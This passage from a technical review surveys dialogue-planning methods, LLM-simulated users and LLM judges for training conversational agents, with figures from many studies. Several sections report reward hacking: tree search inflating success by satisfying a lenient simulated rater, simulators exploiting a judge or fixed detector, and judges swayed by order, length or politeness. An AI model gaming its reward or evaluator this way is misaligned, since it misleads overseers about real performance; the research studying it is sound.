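The emotional appeal has the best average, but the search tries the credibility appeal next because a single simulation is little evidence. Yu and colleagues print the formula without the prior P, although their algorithm computes one. Without the prior, the search would usually try every strategy once before repeating any, which would use seven of ten simulations.

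The next step, expansion, produces these priors. At the newly reached point, GPT-3.5 proposes the next strategy 15 times, and the program adds one to the count of each of the seven strategies so that none has a probability of zero. A strategy proposed eight times gets a prior of (8 + 1) / (15 + 7), or 41%, while one that was never proposed gets 5%.

The evaluation step then estimates how likely the conversation is to succeed from that point. The program adds a line in which the persuader asks for a donation, and GPT-3.5 writes the user's answer ten times. Each answer gets a score from −1 for a refusal to 1 for a donation, and the average is the value of that point. This resembles PPDPP's rater, except that the model answers as the user instead of judging the conversation as an observer.

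Finally, backpropagation updates every strategy along the path with this value. If the credibility appeal had an average of 0.25 from one simulation and a second returns 0.45, its average becomes 0.35 and its count becomes two. After the last simulation, the agent picks the strategy that the search chose most often. It then sends the message already generated for that strategy that led to the highest values in the simulations.

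### Why the search writes several versions of each reply

A move in Go leads to exactly one new position, but the same emotional appeal in a conversation may meet with sympathy, suspicion or a change of subject. If the first simulated user happened to answer that they already give to the charity every month, and the search stored this answer, every plan that began with an emotional appeal would be a plan for a regular donor.

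Yu and colleagues avoid this with what they call open-loop search. Each node in the search tree represents a sequence of strategies rather than particular words. GPT-3.5 writes a new agent message and user reply each time the search passes through a node, until there are three versions. After that, the search picks one of the three at random. A strategy's average value therefore reflects several possible reactions, though three is a small sample of what people might say.

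They tested how much this matters by generating replies with Codex, an older and weaker OpenAI model, and having GPT-3.5 compare them with what the human persuaders had written. GPT-3.5 chose Codex's replies 45% of the time with the full search. This fell to 39% when the search kept a single version of each exchange, almost the same as the 38% for Codex with no search. When GPT-3.5 wrote the replies, the rates were closer together, at 91% for the full search, 88% with single versions and 87% with no search.

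### Minutes per reply

For the main comparison, Yu and colleagues took 154 points from 20 of the human conversations and generated two replies at each, one with search and one without. GPT-3.5 judged which was more persuasive. When both replies were identical, it chose the first 95% of the time, so the program put them in random order.

| Simulations per reply | Run time | GPT-3.5 preferred the reply with search |
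|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 s | 51% |
| 10 | 36 s | 51% |
| 20 | 75 s | 53% |
| 50 | 740 s | 59% |

Running fifty simulations to produce one reply took more than 12 minutes, so ten replies would take about two hours. Ten simulations achieved nearly as much, at 58%, when every untried strategy started with a value of 0.25 instead of zero, which makes the search explore more widely. The judge tended to favour longer replies, though these may be more persuasive because they answer more of the user's doubts.

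GDP-Zero's evaluation, unlike PPDPP's, included conversations with people. Yu and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to chat with one of three systems: GDP-Zero, GPT-3.5 choosing its own strategies, or RAP, an earlier system whose strategies follow expert-written rules. They used the version of GDP-Zero with ten simulations, which took about 35 seconds per reply. Of the 216 people who responded, 74 did not complete the survey, and the researchers removed 31 who could not name the charity or had written too little. That left 40 people for GDP-Zero, 35 for GPT-3.5 and 36 for RAP.

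On a five-point scale, people rated GDP-Zero at 4.3 for increasing their intention to donate, compared with 3.8 for GPT-3.5 and 4.1 for RAP. They also found it more convincing, more natural and less manipulative. On the probability of donating, the rating closest to the goal, GDP-Zero scored 0.79, compared with 0.73 and 0.72 for the other two, a gap that chance could easily have produced in groups of this size. Almost half of the respondents are missing from these figures. If the long waits drove away impatient people, those who stayed with GDP-Zero may have been more favourable to begin with.

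The conversations suggest why search might help. GDP-Zero asked for a donation less often than GPT-3.5 in the first five turns and more often after that. In the comparison of single replies, the judge preferred GDP-Zero's replies more often when the user had just reacted negatively (71%) than positively (59%). Looking ahead should be most useful when the user is reluctant, because asking for money too early can end the conversation.

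### Copying the search into a fast policy

PPDPP chooses a strategy almost instantly but doesn't account for how the user might respond, while GDP-Zero does but is slow. *Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) combines the two in a system called DPDP. During training, tree search chooses the strategies in simulated conversations and a RoBERTa planner learns from the results. In use, the planner chooses alone unless the probabilities of its two best strategies are close together, say 40% and 35%, in which case the search takes over. An exchange in simulation takes three calls to GPT-3.5 when the planner chooses and up to 30 when the search does.

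The planner alone reached a success rate of 0.90 in emotional support, compared with PPDPP's 0.85, so some of the benefit of search survived without the waiting. Handing more decisions to the search raised the rate further:

| Decisions made by search | Success rate | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 3.6 |
| 22% | 0.92 | 3.4 |
| 47% | 0.97 | 3.0 |
| 68% | 0.98 | 2.7 |
| 100% | 0.99 | 2.1 |

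In tutoring, success peaked at 0.98 when the search made half the decisions. In bargaining, full search closed 97% of deals but with a profit ratio of only 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the planner alone.

A success rate of 99% in two exchanges is hard to believe for people in emotional distress. He and colleagues call it "clearly unrealistic" and say that the rater misjudged the patient's state and ended the therapy too early. They add that PPDPP has similar problems. They had already lowered the score for "feels better" from 0.5 to 0.1, which should make early success harder. More search therefore seems to have raised the success rate at least partly by finding more ways to satisfy a lenient rater. The KL penalty addresses the same danger in ordinary RLHF, but here search can cause it without any training.

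He and colleagues also had three people compare 50 of the emotional-support conversations. The raters preferred DPDP's planner to PPDPP overall, but found that PPDPP showed more empathy while DPDP's planner gave more advice. PPDPP had lost to Ask-an-Expert on comforting, despite its higher simulated success rate (0.85 against 0.80).

*A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the search but changes how it uses simulations. Its system, NRPA-GD, simulates whole conversations to the end, keeps the best sequence of strategies so far and makes those strategies more likely in the next attempt. If four strategies each have a probability of 25%, for example, an update with a step size of 1 raises the favoured one to about 48%. A deeper version repeats this procedure several times and learns from the best results.

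On the donation task, the basic version of NRPA-GD took 239 seconds, and GPT-3.5 chose its replies over those produced without search 69% of the time. The deeper version took 1,039 seconds and won 77% of the time, while GDP-Zero took 636 seconds and won 59%. Even the fastest is far too slow for a live chat. The human evaluation compared only the two versions of NRPA-GD with each other, so it does not show whether people would prefer either to GDP-Zero.

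Wang and colleagues also report a success rate of 100% on all three of PPDPP's tasks. In tutoring, the simulated student translated the whole sentence correctly after an average of 1.03 exchanges, and a model with only 0.6 billion parameters needed barely more. Few real students who didn't know the Italian would manage this after one hint. The simulated student is a language model told to act as if it doesn't know the answer, and the search may have found openings after which the model stops following that instruction. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) warns that soft or narrow simulated users lead to brittle policies, and trains its own simulated user to resist the agent.

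Some newer systems avoid calling a language model during the search. *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) deals with agents that narrow down a set of candidates by asking questions. Its search predicts a user's answer by looking up the relevant attribute of the remaining candidates, which takes almost no compute. A separate language model plays the user in the tests, so the agent can't do well merely because it searched against the same simulated user that tests it. *Preference Tree Optimization* (2026) uses search only to produce training data. It simulates several turns after each possible reply, scores the results and turns the scores into preferences between replies. An agent can then learn from these preferences much as it would from human rankings, and it learns to write replies instead of choosing from a list of strategies.

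DialRouter (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *From Myopic Selection to Long-Horizon Awareness*) chooses which of several language models should write the next reply. It does all its searching during training, before anyone uses it. It tries different sequences of models with a simulated user, and a rater checks the conversation against a list of things the user wanted. A small router then learns to imitate the choices found by the search. Because the router can't look ahead, it retrieves a similar moment from the searched conversations and uses what happened next as a hint. This takes about a hundredth of a second.

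In a test with three Qwen models, the best single model fulfilled 77.6% of the simulated users' requirements on average. The router reached 83.3%, and full search during the conversation reached 89.8%, so imitating the search gave nearly half of its improvement over the best single model. Zhang and colleagues trained another router on choices made by looking only one step ahead, and it reached 79.8%. This suggests that most of the first router's advantage came from using labels based on the rest of the conversation.

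## How a language model plays the user

PPDPP's simulated patient was GPT-3.5 with a short prompt. Newer simulated users have more parts, and some run on models that researchers trained to write like human users. The agent learns from whatever the simulated user does, so if that user never acts impatient, for example, the agent gets no practice with impatient people.

### Before language models

Early simulators mostly produced dialogue acts (labelled intentions such as "inform: date = tomorrow") instead of sentences. One early statistical model chose the user's next act based only on the system's last act. *A Sequence-to-Sequence Model for User Simulation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) points out that this made the simulated user incoherent, because earlier turns had no effect.

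*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) gives the simulated user a goal and an agenda, a stack of things it still has to say. In an example from the survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), the user wants three tickets for a Batman film tomorrow and needs to find out the cinema and the starting time. The agenda holds an "inform" act for each known fact, a "request" act for each unknown one, and "bye" at the bottom. At each turn, the simulator takes one or more acts from the top. If the system asks how many people are coming, the simulator puts "inform: three people" on top, so the user says this next.

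*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) considers it a mistake to call this method rule-based, as researchers often do. The method assigns probabilities to changes in the agenda, and a developer can set these by hand or learn them from data. A dialogue policy that Schatzmann and colleagues trained on their simulator performed well in a large test with people.

However, every new domain needed its own facts and acts. Writing all the rules by hand is laborious and takes extensive expert knowledge, according to *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022). The agenda also suits only goals that fit into a list of blanks to fill, and a student's misconception about a proof doesn't fit into one. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* reports that policies overfitted to one simulator often did badly with another simulator or with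 people. This problem persists in simulators that don't use an agenda.

### Building a simulated user today

With a language model, the developer can describe the user in ordinary sentences. Mehri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI*, sort what such a description may contain into five types:

| Part of the description | Example |
|---|---|
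| Task objective | Book a flight |
| Requirement | Add one checked bag |
| Preference | Take the cheapest flight available |
| Profile | You live in New York and are always in a hurry |
| Policy | You are a private person and reveal little about yourself |

The agent does not see the information given to the simulator, because it could then finish the task without talking to the user. It is hard to decide how much the simulator should know. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that a simulator with no goal can't be directed towards a task, while one with a complete script mostly repeats it. The paper uses a short summary of what the user wants and lets the model make up the details. Invented details don't work for τ-bench, a widely used set of airline and retail customer-service tasks, because its scoring program checks whether the agent made exactly the right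 booking or refund. The simulator needs the names, dates and order numbers, and has to avoid revealing them all at once.

The program sends the model the description and the transcript so far and asks for the user's next message. Some simulators first generate private reasoning. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) presents StressSim, which divides the work among three calls to a model. The first call records which parts of the goal are finished, the second plans what the user will do next, and the third puts the plan into words. The third call receives only the plan, so it can't reveal details that the plan leaves out.

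The conversation ends when the model outputs an agreed marker or after a maximum number of exchanges, such as ten in Mehri and colleagues' experiments. Prompted models are bad at ending conversations where a real user would. Naous and colleagues compared where simulators ended conversations with where real users had stopped. GPT-4o had an F1 score of 1 out of 100, and a model they had trained for the purpose scored 64.

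### Role play, real openings, personas and fine-tuning

A role-played simulator is a general model instructed to act as a user. It needs no training data, and a developer can adapt it to a new task in minutes. Its weakness is that companies have trained the underlying model to be a helpful assistant, which is the opposite role.

One easy improvement is to paste in a real user's first message and have the model write only the later ones. This helps because much of the difference between real and simulated users is in how they start. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, found that real users conveyed 56% of their goal in their first message, compared with 70 to 77% for two role-played simulators. But the later messages can still be unrealistic, and the developer can only simulate requests that somebody has already made.

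Another option is to give the simulator a persona. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tests this using 909 conversations between 107 paid workers and nine language models. The workers either got help with a maths problem or wrote a document, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o extracted a profile of the worker from each conversation, covering what they knew or preferred and how they wrote, with more than 25 attributes such as grammar and thoroughness. A GPT-4o simulator with this profile then attempted the same task, and another GPT-4o rated the assistant.

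Without profiles, the simulated students wrote about 90 words per message, while real students wrote 16. The best profile reduced the simulated average to 24. Dou and colleagues then grouped the conversations by assistant and by difficulty or document type, which gave 27 groups per task. They compared the groups' average human and simulated ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when both sets of ratings put the groups in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Profiles raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. A simulated conversation cost about $0.10, compared with $5.33 to $6.50 for a human one.

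These results are encouraging for comparing assistants, but they make the method look somewhat better than it is. Each profile came from the same conversation that the simulator was meant to match, and a developer simulating new users has no such transcript. A correlation also doesn't reflect errors that affect all assistants equally, so simulated users could be much easier to please than people and still rank the assistants correctly. The more profile attributes the prompt listed, the fewer of the user's habits of interaction the model reproduced. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants against simulators in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* and found that personas helped, but less than fine-tuning did.

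Fine-tuned simulators learn from the user's side of real conversations. Naous and colleagues trained their simulator, UserLM, on about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries. GPT-4o wrote a summary of what each user wanted, and UserLM learned to predict each user message from that summary and the earlier messages. It also learned to output an end-of-conversation marker after the assistant's last reply, so a conversation with three user messages gives four training examples.

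UserLM started as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Starting from a version already trained as an assistant gave worse results. On conversations from a different collection, the 8-billion-parameter UserLM had a perplexity of 7, meaning that it was about as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among seven equally likely tokens. An assistant model of the same size, given the same summaries, had a perplexity of 36.

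| | GPT-4o, role-played | UserLM, fine-tuned | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across first messages (0–100) | 74 | 95 | 94 |
| AI detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Left its own question for the assistant to answer | 39% | 94% | – |
| Kept to its goal when the assistant suggested another topic | 71% | 95% | – |

The third row comes from a test in which the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. When playing the user, GPT-4o answered in 61% of cases, reverting to the role of assistant. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in only 20%, so a more capable model isn't necessarily a better simulator.

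Naous and colleagues also tested a GPT-4o assistant on maths and programming tasks, with each simulator playing the user. The assistant scored 74.6% with the role-played GPT-4o user and 57.4% with UserLM. They attribute the drop to more realistic users, but a simulator can also make a task harder by describing it badly. UserLM often added requirements to the original task, such as banning certain Python functions, while the role-played user almost never did.

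### Customers who are too easy

To illustrate these differences, suppose a user asks the travel agent from earlier for a weekend in Portugal, and the agent replies, "Would you prefer beaches or hills?" A role-played user might answer, "Thank you for asking! We would love to walk in the hills. There are two of us, we can travel from 12 to 15 May, and our budget is €900 including flights." A more realistic user might write, "hills i guess. nothing too pricey".

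Both users answered the question, but the first also answered the next three. An agent that trains with users like the first has no reason to learn to ask about dates or money, which multi-turn training is supposed to teach.

Two studies had people take the place of τ-bench's simulated customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people for 165 tasks and compared these participants with 31 simulators. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 of the retail tasks to participants in four countries.

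| Share of user messages | GPT-4o as user | People |
|---|---|---|
| Polite wording (Zhou and colleagues) | 49% | 15% |
| Polite wording (Seshadri and colleagues) | 39% | 20% |
| Short messages (Zhou and colleagues) | 1% | 29% |
| Expressions of uncertainty (Zhou and colleagues) | 15% | 7% |
| Switching to another approach (Zhou and colleagues) | 19% | 8% |

The simulated customers were also less likely than people to blame the agent. When something goes wrong, they tend to suggest another way forward, while a person might complain that the situation is ridiculous. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent, GPT-5.2, completed 64% of tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 78%.

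Telling the simulator about these faults is not enough. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a persona prompt for GPT-5-mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behaviour, but the overall similarity score fell from 71 to 65.

StressSim instead looks for the most difficult customer who still wants the same thing. A language model rewrites the planner's instructions over several rounds, for example to have the user reveal information later, and keeps the versions that make the agent fail most. The search penalizes conversations in which the user hides necessary facts or becomes obstructive. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the rewritten instructions reduced the success rate of an agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash from 59% to 38%, and its probability of succeeding four times in a row from 32% to 10%. StressSim is useful for finding an agent's weaknesses, but its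 results show little about how the agent would perform with typical customers.

### Forgetting or changing the goal

A simulated user can also fail by losing track of its goal. Mehri and colleagues classified the failures in about 50 conversations where two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, played the user. In 33% of the failures, the simulator confused parts of its goal, for example by returning two items when it should have returned one and exchanged the other. In 23%, it contradicted its instructions, in one case by inventing credit card details. In 21%, it ended the conversation too early or never ended it. In the rest, it ran out of turns or got stuck on one part of the goal.

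During training, such mistakes make the reward inaccurate. If the customer asks for two returns but the scoring program expects one return and one exchange, an agent that correctly processes both returns gets no credit, and training will discourage it from doing what the customer asked.

Mehri and colleagues' remedy is User Goal State Tracking, in which a language model breaks the goal into parts and updates the status of each part after every exchange. Objectives and requirements start as "incomplete" and can become "attempted" or "complete". "Attempted" means the user did what it could but the agent failed, so the agent's mistake doesn't count against the simulator. Preferences count as misaligned until the user expresses them. The profile and policies start as aligned and switch permanently to misaligned the first time the user violates them.

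The simplest way to use the tracker is to add the current statuses to the simulator's prompt before each message. Because this requires many extra calls to a large model, Mehri and colleagues also trained small models to keep track themselves. The small models first imitated 1,000 conversations in which Llama 3.3 70B had received the statuses and written out its reasoning. They then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward of 0.5 for each of the five types of instruction that a message respected. The table gives the average share of instructions that Llama 3.1 8B followed by the end of a conversation:

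| | τ-bench airline | τ-bench retail | MultiWOZ Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 82% | 83% | 73% |
| Statuses added to the prompt | 87% | 86% | 72% |
| Imitation | 87% | 84% | 74% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 91% | 86% | 80% |

The gain on airline tasks is the most convincing, since none of the training goals came from that domain. On retail tasks, showing the statuses alone worked as well as all the training. However, showing the statuses reduced the average of Google's Gemma 3 27B from 83% to 74% on MultiWOZ Challenge, a set of 150 difficult goals that Mehri and colleagues produced with the help of language models and human annotators.

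The averages also obscure a decline in how well the trained Llama model kept to its profile. On MultiWOZ Challenge, it did so in only 59% of cases, down from 74%, even though it fulfilled nearly all its task objectives, up from 86%. Policies, such as revealing little, remained the weakest part on all three sets, at 44 to 62%. These figures are uncertain because the same tracking method supplied both the reward and the final score, and human annotators agreed with its judgments on policies only 73% of the time.

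### How close simulated users come to people

Rates of politeness or forgetfulness don't directly show whether a simulator predicts how an agent will do with people. Seshadri and colleagues tested this. They first ran a GPT-4o agent five times on each retail task with GPT-4o as the customer, and chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. People then played the same customers, with about 40 participants in most groups and four tasks each. The measure of error is

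error = Σᵢ wᵢ · |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the agent's success rates with human and simulated users at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level. If the agent succeeded with 50% of people and 60% of simulated users at every level, the error would be 10 percentage points.

For participants in the United States it was 15 points. The agent succeeded with 31% of people on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated customer, and with only 39% on tasks where it had succeeded with the simulated customer three times out of five. The way the tasks were chosen partly explains the first gap, because an agent with a true success rate of 20% has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row. It can't easily explain the second gap, though with three tasks per level neither gap is precise.

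The error also depended on who the people were. It was 12 points for White speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded with 51% of the first group and 39% of the second, and the difference was larger among people over 55 (52% and 33%). For young adults in India, Kenya and Nigeria, the error was between 16 and 19 points. A simulator that looks adequate on average can therefore fail to show that an agent serves some people much worse than others.

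The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. Human customers were more often at fault, typically through a misunderstanding or by following the instructions only partly. A developer who studied only simulated failures would put too little effort into helping confused customers.

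Zhou and colleagues combined several comparisons into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. It averages six scores: four for behaviour, one for how well the simulator predicts the agent's success, and one for how closely its ratings of the agent match people's. To compare a rate of behaviour M in the simulator with the human rate H, they compute

100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For politeness, the figures are 49.0% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for people, so the score is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. Separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76, and UserLM scored 62, below most of the general models.

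UserLM's low score does not necessarily contradict Naous and colleagues' results, because the tasks were very different. UserLM learned from conversations in which people could ask ChatGPT for whatever they liked. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, and UserLM sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It also put 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers, in each message, compared with 2.6 for people. Agents succeeded less often with each of the study's four fine-tuned simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to the simulators' poor instruction-following rather than their realism. This supports the suspicion that UserLM made Naous and colleagues' tasks harder partly by describing them badly.

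The index compares only average rates, so a simulator that was mildly impatient in every conversation could score as a match for a population in which most people are calm and a few are furious. The human participants were also acting, since they had received the same instructions as the simulator and had no money at stake.

### Training simulators by reinforcement learning

Imitation, as in UserLM, rewards a simulator for reproducing the exact message that a person wrote, although the same person could have written many others. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead reward messages that could pass as the user's own. A language model reads the user's earlier messages, compares the simulator's next message with the real one, and scores from 1 to 7 which is more likely to be real. A score of 4 means that it can't tell, and higher scores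 favour the simulator. The reward is

(min(score, 5) − 1) / 6

so a score of 4 earns 0.5 and anything from 5 upwards earns 0.67. The cap is there because a message that looks more human than a real person's is probably exploiting the judge, which happened in early experiments.

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, then showed 360 people pairs of real and simulated messages and asked them to pick the real one. People would choose a perfect simulator's message 50% of the time. In chats with AI assistants, they chose the simulator's message 57% of the time, compared with 49% after imitation alone and 50% with a reward for matching the real message's content. On Reddit discussions, the figures were 50%, 41% and 52%, respectively. In chats, people already couldn't tell simulated messages from real ones after imitation alone, and reinforcement learning seems to have slightly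 overshot 50% despite the cap. The test covered only single messages in existing conversations, so it doesn't show whether the simulator could pursue a goal over several turns.

In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) have the judge write a criticism of the simulator's message as well as score it, since a score alone doesn't show what was wrong. The criticism might be that the user was too polite. The simulator then tries again with the criticism in its prompt. Training compares all the first and second attempts and makes the better ones more likely, even when the prompt contains no criticism, so the simulator doesn't need feedback once it is in use.

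They call the resulting model DITTO and tested it on ten kinds of human simulation, two of which concern users of AI systems. Scores run from 0 to 1:

| | GPT-5.4, prompted | Starting model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With written criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorBench | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| UserLLM | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement, and the criticism added less. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model clearly beat a much more capable model that was only prompted.

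Gul and colleagues set out to train one simulator that both follows its goal and sounds natural. Their model, UserLM-2.0, starts from imitation, as the first UserLM did, and then receives one reward per conversation:

reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal's details that the user conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if a detector classifies the user's messages as human-written, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 if the user leaves once it has conveyed everything and subtracts 0.2 if it leaves before that. A simulated user that conveys four of five details, passes the detector and leaves too early scores 0.8 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.6. One that conveys all five and leaves on time, but fails the detector because its prose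 is too polished, scores 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2.

The detector is a small network that learns to tell real conversations from simulated ones. With a fixed detector, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing unnaturally few and long messages. Gul and colleagues therefore retrain the detector on the simulator's latest conversations every 25 steps.

To evaluate a simulator, they count the conversations that are valid, meaning that the user conveyed at least 80% of the goal, ended the conversation, passed the quality check and fooled at least one of three detectors:

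| | Goal conveyed | Ended the conversation | Passed as human | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, role-played | 80% | 50% | 10% | 7% |
| Imitation only | 76% | 63% | 68% | 28% |
| RL without the naturalness reward | 90% | 56% | 42% | 21% |
| RL without the coverage and termination rewards | 90% | 30% | 81% | 19% |
| RL with a fixed detector | 89% | 73% | 11% | 8% |
| UserLM-2.0 (all rewards) | 88% | 83% | 72% | 46% |
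| Real users | 96% | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The table shows the trade-off between control and realism. Rewarding only control made the simulator follow its goal more closely but sound less human. Without the coverage and termination rewards, it sounded more human but often failed to end the conversation. It still conveyed most of its goal, probably because the detector was also given the goal and could learn that real users usually state theirs. The simulator trained with a fixed detector did worse on naturalness than the one trained with no naturalness reward, and so did two versions in which a prompted language model judged naturalness.

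Even with the full reward, some of the trade-off remained. Gul and colleagues trained a separate detector on each simulator's habits. On average, these detectors gave conversations from the imitation-only model a 25% probability of being real, but those from UserLM-2.0 only 9%. A general detector trained on all the simulators also rated UserLM-2.0 as less human, at 36% compared with 51%. Only Pangram, an existing commercial detector, rated it as more human, at 59% compared with 51%. UserLM-2.0 could still pass as human more often overall because a conversation needs to fool only one of the three detectors.

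Complicated goals remain the hardest. When the goal had one part, 91% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 88% of real users' conversations. With seven parts, 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 82% for real users.

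## How a language model scores progress towards the goal

A simulated user keeps the conversation going, but the agent learns nothing from it until something turns the conversation into a number. Suppose a customer wants a walking holiday in the Portuguese hills for two people, from 12 to 15 May, for at most €900. The travel agent books the right place, dates and number of people, never asks about the budget, and signs off warmly. The trip costs €960. In this invented case, four kinds of rating could give quite different verdicts:

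| Method | What it uses | Possible verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state | The booking and a list of correct bookings | 0, because the price is too high |
| Judge with a rubric | The transcript and the customer's hidden goal | 0.75, for three requirements out of four |
| Comparison | This transcript and another one | Better than a conversation that ended without a booking |
| Simulated user's own rating | The conversation as the user experienced it | 5 out of 5, if the user overlooks the price |

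An agent that trains on the last verdict has no reason to start asking about money.

### Checking the outcome

τ-bench compares the database after the conversation with the state that a correct solution would have left. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For airline and retail tasks, its successor τ²-bench also checks whether the agent told the customer everything the customer needed to know. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, report both checks separately. On airline tasks, the open model Qwen2.5-14B gave the necessary information in 88% of conversations but left the database correct in only 20%, and it passed both checks in 16%.

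Checking the final state against the correct one takes almost no compute, and a friendly tone can't influence the result. But the developer must know the correct state in advance, which is impossible for goals like calming a user. The check also ignores partial progress. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted to return a vacuum cleaner, headphones and a smart watch. The agent overlooked the vacuum cleaner in the order, returned the other two items and scored 0, the same as if it had returned nothing.

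Zhou and colleagues point out that the check can also reject a valid solution that its designers didn't foresee. The check gives the same score to an agent that completes a request and one that correctly refuses a request the company's policy forbids, although customers may feel very differently about the two. In their study with 451 people, τ-bench's reward was largely unrelated to how people rated the conversation's quality.

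### What the judge gets to see

A rubric judge is a language model that reads the transcript and scores it against written criteria, as PPDPP's multiple-choice rater did. It can assess more if it also receives the user's hidden goal and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands the agent sends to the booking system.

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. The study ran 14 models, most of them with two settings, on τ²-bench's airline and retail tasks with a simulated customer. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the conversations in two roles. As a supervisor, it saw the goal and the tool calls, and prioritized company policy and solving the problem. As a shopper, it saw neither and rated how the conversation felt. Three people also rated 150 of the transcripts without knowing the outcome.

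| Rater | Failures among conversations rated satisfactory | Failures among all conversations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude as supervisor | 20% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Claude as shopper | 33% | 40% | 0.49 |
| Three people | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The people's ratings were no better than chance at predicting success. They found only 40 conversations satisfactory, a small sample, but Claude as shopper rated thousands of conversations and also did no better than chance. A transcript can read well even when the agent has politely confirmed a change to the wrong order.

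Seeing the goal reduces this problem but does not remove it. People also rated 150 of the transcripts, which contained more failures. Of the 63 conversations in this set that the supervisor rated satisfactory, 30 had failed.

The supervisor was much better at ranking agents than at judging single conversations. Its ranking of 25 model configurations correlated at 0.94 with their ranking by actual success. However, when two configurations' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time. Reinforcement learning usually compares conversations by the same policy, so the AUC of 0.73 matters more than the correlation of 0.94 when choosing a judge for training.

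### Comparing two conversations

A language model judge can compare two conversations instead of scoring each one, which removes the need to define what deserves a 4 out of 5. But the comparison only ranks them, so it can place one failed conversation above another without showing that both failed.

*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comparing two chats is easier for a language model than scoring each one separately. It used 1,636 recorded chats between strangers, who had answered questions afterwards about how well the chat went. Four fairly small open models either scored each chat separately or picked the better of two. When one chat was among the most successful and the other among the least, the best text judge, Qwen3.5-27B, was right 91% of the time when comparing and 90% when scoring separately. On less extreme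 pairs, it was right 65% and 63% of the time. Two of the other models chose whichever chat came first about 90% of the time. Running each comparison in both orders reveals this bias, but a judge that always picks the first chat then produces only ties.

Length can also mislead a judge. Always choosing the longer transcript was right for 83% of the extreme pairs, presumably because strangers who get on keep talking. Züfle and colleagues also collected 200 calls in which people booked or changed flights with a human agent or one of four AI voice systems. For these calls, always choosing the shorter one picked the call that handled the task better 65% of the time. None of the judges beat this rule, while people agreed with one another 84% of the time. The study didn't measure whether the judges favoured longer conversations, but a judge that did would appear accurate on the chats even though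 it would do badly on the flight calls.

### Why repeating the question does not remove bias

Averaging several verdicts on the same transcript, as PPDPP did with ten, reduces random error but not any bias the verdicts share.

Suppose a curt conversation that solves the customer's problem deserves 4 out of 5, and a polite one that doesn't solve it deserves 3. The judge scores the first correctly on average but adds 1.3 points to the second for politeness, so the second averages 4.3. Each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

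| Scores averaged per conversation | Chance that the failed conversation wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 75% |
| 100 | 98% |

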